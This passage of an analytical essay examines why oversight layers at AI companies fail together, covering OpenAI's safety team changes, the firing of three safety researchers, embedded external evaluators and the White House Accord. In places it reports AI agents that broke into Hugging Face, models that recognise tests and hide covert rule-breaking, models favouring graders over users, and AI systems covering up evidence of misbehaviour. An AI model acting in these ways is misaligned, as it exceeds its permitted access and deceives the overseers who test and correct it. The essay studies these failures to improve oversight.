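In the same testimony, Kolter described the Preparedness team as a separate group that dealt with the company's Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial on August 18.

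The two accounts agree that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, but they differ on whether the people doing this work still form a team. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing who belongs to the team, who leads it and who combines its findings.

The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and ran it for about five months before moving to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI. Jain was also new, because Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, left in July when the company folded safety back into its research division. So even if the team survived, the directors had to deal with new people in two of the most important safety jobs within weeks of the worst incident in the company's history.

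OpenAI paused work on Astra in August because of its hacking ability, so the company could still act on a dangerous result, whatever happened to the team. The Next Web notes that OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision. The new arrangement may have worked, or tests designed by the old team may still have been effective.

### One team or many

Companies have good reasons to spread safety experts across their teams. Warnings sent to a central team can end up "filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web puts it, and the people who write that team's assessments may not know the model best. An expert in biological weapons who sits beside the engineers can object to a design before they build it. Many security departments have reorganised this way for the same reason.

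It may be nobody's job to connect different experts' findings. The leaders who repaired OpenAI's systems days before the Hugging Face breach, for example, didn't know what on-call staff had already learned. Dividing experts by subject could make this kind of failure more common, especially when a danger involves several subjects, such as a model that is good at both hacking and research on improving itself.

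The breach is also evidence against relying on a central team, because it happened while OpenAI still had one. Having that team did not guarantee that the on-call staff would report their findings to it, or that it had the authority to stop the tests.

Who the experts report to probably matters more than where they sit. A cybersecurity expert whose manager is responsible for a launch has to oppose that manager to delay it. OpenAI says the experts report to the head of safety, which avoids the most direct conflict. But safety has been part of research since July, so the conflict may recur one level higher.

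### Changes at other companies

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported, and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. Google DeepMind instead gathered existing and new safety groups into one organisation in early 2024. Former xAI employees told The Verge in February 2026 that the company had largely abandoned safety work.

In November 2026, Anthropic's management used its power over staff to strengthen safety work by moving technical employees to alignment and other projects. This helps safety if the work is useful, but it doesn't make the alignment staff more independent, because the same managers could move those employees back.

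OpenAI's list is the longest, though this may partly reflect how closely reporters follow the company and how many of its former employees talk to them. Some changes at other companies would be hard for outsiders to notice. Google DeepMind, for example, no longer names the internal councils that review its safety decisions, so it could merge or close one without altering its published framework.

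### Three dismissals

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

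OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later cited a pattern of misconduct and a breach of trust, but didn't describe the information or say who had received it. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted by Chan (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

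Each of the three fired OpenAI safety team members described a different reason for the firing. Korbak said that the head of safety told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when Forlini asked about them.

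Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. He says OpenAI told him that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three critics of the industry. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email.

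Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their defence on October 8 in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI had given Wang access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, that its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed, discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

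Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the breach. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings (relayed by EconoTimes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026).

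Disappearing messages make OpenAI's concern easier to understand. A company can't check what its employees have shared after the messages disappear, and it will be reluctant to show evaluators its secrets if staff ignore the agreed channels. But people also use such messages to protect confidential information, as Sutskever did with his 2023 memo about Altman.

Both sides could be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, and Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they stood, which is a slightly weaker claim than that he never broke one. An employee can do what a manager asked and later find that it breaks a rule. Without seeing the rules, the dates and the messages, outsiders can't tell whether this happened or whether OpenAI used its rules as a pretext.

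The letter went to three bodies with oversight roles: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. None of the three seems to have replied publicly. The Safety and Security Committee may have looked into the matter privately, but employees worried about their own jobs would have had no way to know.

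OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The fired employees who wrote the letter had feared that the company would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, METR became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors in November.

### Why contact with METR affects three layers

The safety team lost experienced people in the dismissals, and METR lost a contact with inside knowledge of the investigation. The dismissals may also have affected the board, which can use an evaluator's findings to check what managers tell it. Balesni had also been talking to directors. If employees believe that talking to an evaluator or a director can end their careers, one decision by management has made the safety team, the board and external evaluators less effective, even if the decision was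 justified.

In an invented example, a tester who finds a danger reports it 90% of the time. The report can reach the board through managers or an outside evaluator, each of whom independently passes on half the reports. At least one of them passes on a given report 75% of the time, so the board hears about 67.5% of the dangers the tester finds (0.9 × 0.75). If fear of dismissal makes the tester report only half the dangers, that falls to 37.5%. Adding a second evaluator, who also independently passes on half the tester's reports, would raise it only to about 44%. The board would hear about at most half the dangers, however many such evaluators the company added. This limit doesn't apply to an evaluator who can find the danger without the tester's help.

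Vague rules make staff more afraid to talk to METR. If OpenAI had published a strict list of what staff may tell METR, careful employees could have kept talking within its limits. When they don't know the limits, the safest course is to say very little. The company could therefore protect both its secrets and its oversight better by explaining the rules, even if it can't discuss the three cases.

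Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier dismissal from OpenAI raised the same problem. Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for the board's resignation, wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security. By his account, he shared it with the board after a serious security incident, OpenAI reprimanded him for doing so, and it later fired him for leaking information that he says wasn't confidential. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that this was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. Companies need confidentiality rules, but managers who interpret and enforce those rules can easily use them to punish staff who go around management.

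### Resignations and public letters

Safety staff who lose an argument inside the company can resign, and outsiders sometimes learn more from a resignation than they would from an official report. Leike's criticism in 2024 alerted the public to a conflict that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Daniel Kokotajlo had left a month earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that he described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about AGI risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

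A resignation is hard to interpret unless the person explains it. Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned", according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo could only guess why most other people had left. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures from OpenAI in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including that of Fidji Simo, who moved to a part-time role because of illness. With so many departures, another one is weak evidence of a safety problem.

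Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. Outsiders couldn't tell whether other former employees stayed quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and it later released most former employees from the promise.

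In 2025, former employees urged regulators in a public letter to halt OpenAI's restructuring and make sure the nonprofit kept control, Fortune reported. The restructuring went ahead that October, but the nonprofit kept control. Other groups had campaigned for the same thing, so it is hard to know how much the letter contributed.

A resignation weakens the layer of oversight that the person leaves. Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August 2024. Their replacements need time to learn which tests are unreliable and which executives will listen. The employees most worried about a company's direction are probably the most likely to leave, so those who remain may be less inclined to object to the next launch. Leike and John Schulman, another senior researcher, both joined Anthropic, so OpenAI's directors could no longer rely on their knowledge when reviewing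 OpenAI's models.

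## What outside evaluators depend on

External evaluators don't answer to the company's managers or lose their jobs for delaying a launch, so they seem the least likely to fail along with safety teams and boards. But they need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the way the company tests it. The company also decides how long they stay and has a say in what they publish. Some evaluators take its money, and some have friends or former colleagues on its staff.

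These ties matter most when the company's own checks have already failed. Managers won't think to show an evaluator a danger they have missed, and they can leave a known danger out of the agreement if they want to hide it.

### Three ways to let evaluators in

In August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of their agreements.

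| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Four assessors at OpenAI, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | What the agents did from July 7 to 13 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each assessor |
| Time | Six days on site | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Contact with staff | Conversations arranged by OpenAI | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | For Apollo Research, mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
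| Internal messages | Not stated | Not stated, but METR can use internal tools | None, according to a critic |
| Redaction | Not stated | Only within narrow categories | Confidential or non-public information |
| Delay | Not stated | Not stated, but Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request one |
| Payment | None | None | None for METR or Transluce |

("Not stated" means that the published summaries of the terms leave the point open.)

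Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to treating evaluators as employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can make METR redact material such as customers' data, legal advice or details of how it builds its models, but METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

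On September 12, after Anthropic made its pledge, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Transluce describes the access it got two months later as "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible organisations, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

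OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to go slowly on details, such as how to record conversations with staff. It's a weaker reason for offering less than the CEO had promised, especially as Anthropic had begun a fuller version a month earlier, also without standards. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If they do, the November terms will look more like a cautious start than a retreat from the CEO's promise.

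### What the company chooses to show

The August investigation is the clearest case of a company setting limits that left out its own mistakes. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from July 7, the day it restarted its hacking tests, to July 13. This left out the agents' behaviour in May, the alert on June 27 and the intrusion that staff found on July 5. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR and Redwood Research disclosed these limits and noted that they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

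There is an innocent explanation for the dates, since the agents attacked Hugging Face that week, and a brief investigation has to leave things out. But as a result, outsiders examined what the agents did, and OpenAI itself examined what its staff did. If OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is wrong or incomplete, the outside investigation does little to help readers find out.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by disclosing what it asked for and didn't get. Transluce can request more access from OpenAI during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. However, evaluators can ask only for things they know or suspect exist.

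Employees can tell evaluators about an odd test result or a system that nobody monitors, which an evaluator reading official documents might never come across. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. Under Apollo Research's terms, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on OpenAI's approved list. An employee who wants to report something that managers have ignored is unlikely to accept those conditions, particularly after the October dismissals.

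Apollo Research also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm a claim. The rule has some merit, since an evaluator who repeated second-hand stories could mislead the public and treat individuals unfairly. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo about Altman relied heavily on such stories. But when no document backs up an employee's account, the rule lets OpenAI keep that account out of the published report.

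Companies also have security reasons for limiting access. In an August notice in its *Updates*, METR reported that it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that no sensitive information got out. Still, the risk of a leak is a better reason to have evaluators work on the company's own machines, as they do in both embedded programmes, than to show them less.

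### Findings that arrive late

Evaluators who test a finished model just before launch face the same launch deadline as everyone else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons to start earlier. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

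Embedded evaluators can work throughout development, so a rival's announcement is less likely to cut their review short. For the same reason, METR designed its earlier Frontier Risk Report as an exercise it could repeat periodically. But a review that isn't tied to a launch may not finish before the company acts. METR published its assessment of whether Anthropic's models as of July 15 had crossed one of the company's warning thresholds in November, 16 weeks after that date. Anthropic could have heard METR's view privately before then, but by the time the public and lawmakers saw it, the models were already old by the industry's standards.

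Fixed terms create a milder form of the same problem. Transluce's six-week term starts in early December and includes Christmas and New Year, when many of the people it might want to question will be away. If an assessor has only six weeks and waits several days for a response to each request, it may leave the hardest questions for next time.

### Permission to publish

An evaluator can find a danger that the company missed and still be unable to explain it to anyone else. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which was much broader than the right it described when it announced the embedded programme. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence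 it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because the assessment was about how AI accelerates AI research, and publishing a company's best methods could intensify the race that puts pressure on every layer of oversight. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts would have been especially useful for interpreting that evidence, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

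A committee of the British House of Commons ran into this problem when it asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". So Parliament, which might have served as a further check on both the company and the evaluator, had to trust METR's findings without being able to verify them.

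The need for permission can affect a report even before anything is redacted. Until companies approved the use of their information in METR's Frontier Risk Report, they could leave the pilot without public notice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed. Readers wouldn't have known if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings.

METR admitted that its reliance on good relations with the companies also influenced smaller decisions. It contested few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author might do the same, but METR, unlike most authors, needs its subjects' permission to write the next report. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole.

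Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one such model led the attack on Hugging Face. But it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take concerns directly to that committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. The directors will therefore get information that management hasn't filtered. That could weaken the sequential dependence that left OpenAI's board so poorly informed in 2023, provided the directors have time to read the findings and are willing to act on them.

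### Who pays the evaluators

METR depends on donations, and names foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one company.

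METR does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. It probably has enough money to buy at least some of that usage itself. It couldn't buy access to an unreleased model or an internal incident report, so a company that wanted to punish METR would do more harm by ending that access than by charging for tokens.

Transluce, also a nonprofit, isn't taking payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and desks. Goodfire, by contrast, is a business that studies the internal workings of AI models, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's assessment, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

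Goodfire may do OpenAI a lot of good in that role, since it will help researchers find faults during training. But it is a poor candidate for an independent check on OpenAI's management, because one of the companies it might criticise owns part of it and another has been a possible buyer. Goodfire refused the offer, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but its shareholders still have a financial interest in staying on good terms with the industry.

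The most direct example of a company paying its evaluator is Anthropic, which is paying the consulting firm Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's findings forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, Accenture could therefore lose a client's goodwill and disrupt its own work.

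Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, and that it was paying directly because neither source existed. Four weeks later it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The people who run this programme inside Accenture may feel dependent on Anthropic because their budget depends on Anthropic renewing it, even if Accenture could argue that it is too large to depend on any one client. Credit rating agencies had the same kind of conflict before 2008.

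### The same people in different jobs

AI safety is a small field, and the same people work in several layers of oversight. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The centre's evaluation team became METR, a separate organisation, in December 2023. Christiano later worked for the US government as head of safety at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now sits on the safety committee at OpenAI, which METR is assessing.

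Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote the August report on the Hugging Face breach and announced it on Redwood Research's website. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. So the two organisations behind the investigation were less separate than readers of the report might assume.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that many METR employees who deal with Anthropic might have one by the same standard. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

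The point about authority is right, and it applies to every evaluator in the three arrangements. The point about friendships is harder to assess. An auditor with no ties to the industry might not know what to ask for, whereas someone who has trained advanced models, or worked beside people who do, will know where a test is likely to go wrong and when an executive's answer is evasive. Anthropic lists this kind of expertise first among the things an evaluator needs.

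People who learned a subject together tend to agree on which dangers are worth looking for. If the safety team, the evaluator and the best-informed director all think that some danger is years away, perhaps none of them will test for it. Friendship could also affect whom they blame. It is easier to report that a monitoring system has gaps than to report that a former colleague left them there to meet a deadline.

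Recruiting evaluators from other backgrounds would do more to reduce failures caused by loyalty than failures caused by the difficulty of the task. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at both universities failed on the hard cases. An evaluator from a bank or an aviation authority may be more willing to criticise managers but no better at noticing that a model is hiding an ability. A team that includes both new and existing evaluators would probably do better than either group alone.

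Governments don't necessarily provide the independence that outside evaluators lack. The British institute helps to fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for advice on assessing loss of control. Both are sensible uses of scarce expertise, but if METR's methods have a flaw, officials who learned those methods may repeat it.

METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between an overseer and the organisation they oversaw. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot. It can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could misuse the same power to keep out a tough critic.

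### Findings that companies would not have chosen

Despite these ties, METR has published conclusions that were awkward for its hosts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one example. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

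METR could make this criticism only because it had read the private version. A reader who learns only that a company is below a round threshold such as 2 will usually assume that it isn't as close as 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This suggests that Anthropic's own assessors were too relaxed about a judgement the company admits is subjective. In October, METR also reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents.

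Neither company cut off METR's access. OpenAI announced its new agreement less than a month after the October report. Anthropic had accepted METR as an embedded evaluator after a METR employee found new vulnerabilities in its monitoring in March. An evaluator that expected to lose access after every unfavourable report would have strong reasons to stay quiet, so this record should make METR, and perhaps other evaluators, somewhat more willing to report problems.

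The reports also reached people with more power than METR. According to NPR, the November assessment of Anthropic raised concern about how close companies are to using AI to build better AI without human help, and led to calls for new regulation. The British committee wrote to Anthropic about it the same month.

This evidence is limited in two ways. None of these findings required the company to give up a launch or a large sum of money, so we can't infer from them how a company would treat an evaluator whose finding did. Most of the examples also come from METR, which has more money and a stronger reputation than most of its peers. A smaller organisation hoping for a contract or a second invitation might have worded its findings more cautiously.

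### Tests that a model can recognise

An evaluator with full access, plenty of time and independent funding can still make the same mistake as the company if both rely on the same kind of test. The best-known danger is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. When the evaluator repeats the safety team's tests on such a model, both see good behaviour that may not continue in real use, even if nobody has cheated or given in to pressure.

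*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes tests of a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests rather than becoming more honest.

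OpenAI has since replaced o3, so the exact figures may not apply to current models, but later joint work by the two organisations gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. They found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they predict a grader will prefer over what the user asked for. A model with that tendency has a reason to detect whether it is being graded.

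Two reviews can agree and both be wrong if they use the same kind of test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. The company runs 1,000 tests and sees about 5 cases of misbehaviour. An outside evaluator runs 1,000 more tests of the same kind and also sees about 5. Both report a rate of 0.5%, one twentieth of the real rate, and the company cites the second result as confirmation of the first. If the evaluator had used tests that the model recognised only half the time, it would have seen about 50 cases.

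In this example, hiring a third evaluator to run the same tests would add only false confidence, even if it had no links to the company. A company employee with a more realistic test would be more useful, because the flaw is in the testing method.

Evaluators may not yet have a good method to switch to. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on various alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people talk about auditing companies' safety claims before anyone knows how to make a claim that an auditor could check. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch in comments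 on the Anthropic arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Embedded access can help with this because it lets evaluators study models doing real work. Apollo Research will look for signs that models have tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, although training is itself a form of grading. But METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and evaluators who read the same altered logs as the safety team will probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

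## Ways to make the layers fail separately

A remedy for correlated failure has to free at least one layer from a deadline, funding source or information source it shares with the others. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from pollution audits in India.

### An experiment with 473 factories

In Gujarat, the most polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year field experiment on 473 factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) randomly assigned about half to new rules.

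| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The experimenters, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covered proper measurement |
| What happened to a careless or dishonest auditor | Usually nothing | Independent technicians repeated a random sample of readings, and in the second year accuracy affected pay |

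Under the ordinary rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was over the limit. The plants they audited then cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The regulator could punish offenders, so honest reports gave plants a reason to pollute less.

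The experiment freed one layer, the auditors, from the influence of the factory's money, which was one common cause of failure. That also helped the regulator, which relied on the auditors' reports. But the new rules took effect together, so it's hard to tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the fixed fee or the repeat measurements.

### What carries over to AI

The incentive to please a client carries over directly. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $2 million for a review, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of another contract after a mild report but only 50% after a harsh one. Harshness then costs the evaluator $800,000 on average (0.4 × $2 million). If somebody else assigns the work, it costs nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

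Repeat measurements carry over less well to AI evaluation. If technicians repeat one reading in five, an auditor who fakes ten readings has an 11% chance that none of them will be checked (0.8¹⁰). A second team could rerun some of an evaluator's tests on an AI model, and would catch invented or careless scores. But technicians at a factory measure the pollution itself, while a score on a hacking test is only indirect evidence of what a model could do in real use. If the test fails to draw out an ability, running it again will probably fail too.

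One partial substitute is to plant a fault and see who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it, and three found the aim. An authority could slip such models into evaluators' ordinary work to learn which evaluators look hard enough, but this would test only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

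### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls that the companies agreed to set up. The White House published deadlines for these controls in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

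| What each company should have | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
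| An independent committee of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from internal and external auditors | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Some were already doing part of what they promised (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

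The accord could most help directors who now hear about risks mainly from executives, since OpenAI was the only signatory that Stelling and colleagues judged to have a proper board risk committee. Such a committee is less exposed to sequential dependence if an outside auditor can report to it without managers editing the findings first.

The accord does much less about money and deadlines. The companies hire the auditors, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under the timetable, a company can hire its auditor the day it announces a roadmap for the controls, and its directors can meet to review compliance the day the minimum standards come into force, so the first review may have little to examine.

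Auditors themselves have raised the first problem. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor warns that careless firms will undercut careful ones unless the accord gets rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell assessments and might gain business from strict rules, but evidence from Gujarat suggests they are right.

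The argument for the accord is that companies can start now, while Congress is still debating. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The accord is weakest on the race, because a company can meet all four commitments and still rush a launch.

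### Three state laws

State laws have more force. The table draws on summaries by two law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and Wilson Sonsini, and on a guide from the software distributor Carahsoft. The source for New York's deadline is The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
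| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

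The ban on financial interests removes one shared cause of failure. Goodfire, for instance, probably couldn't audit Anthropic, because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. It's less clear whether the ban would cover a large commercial relationship like Anthropic's with Accenture. That may depend on how Illinois interprets "financial interest". Even with the ban, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

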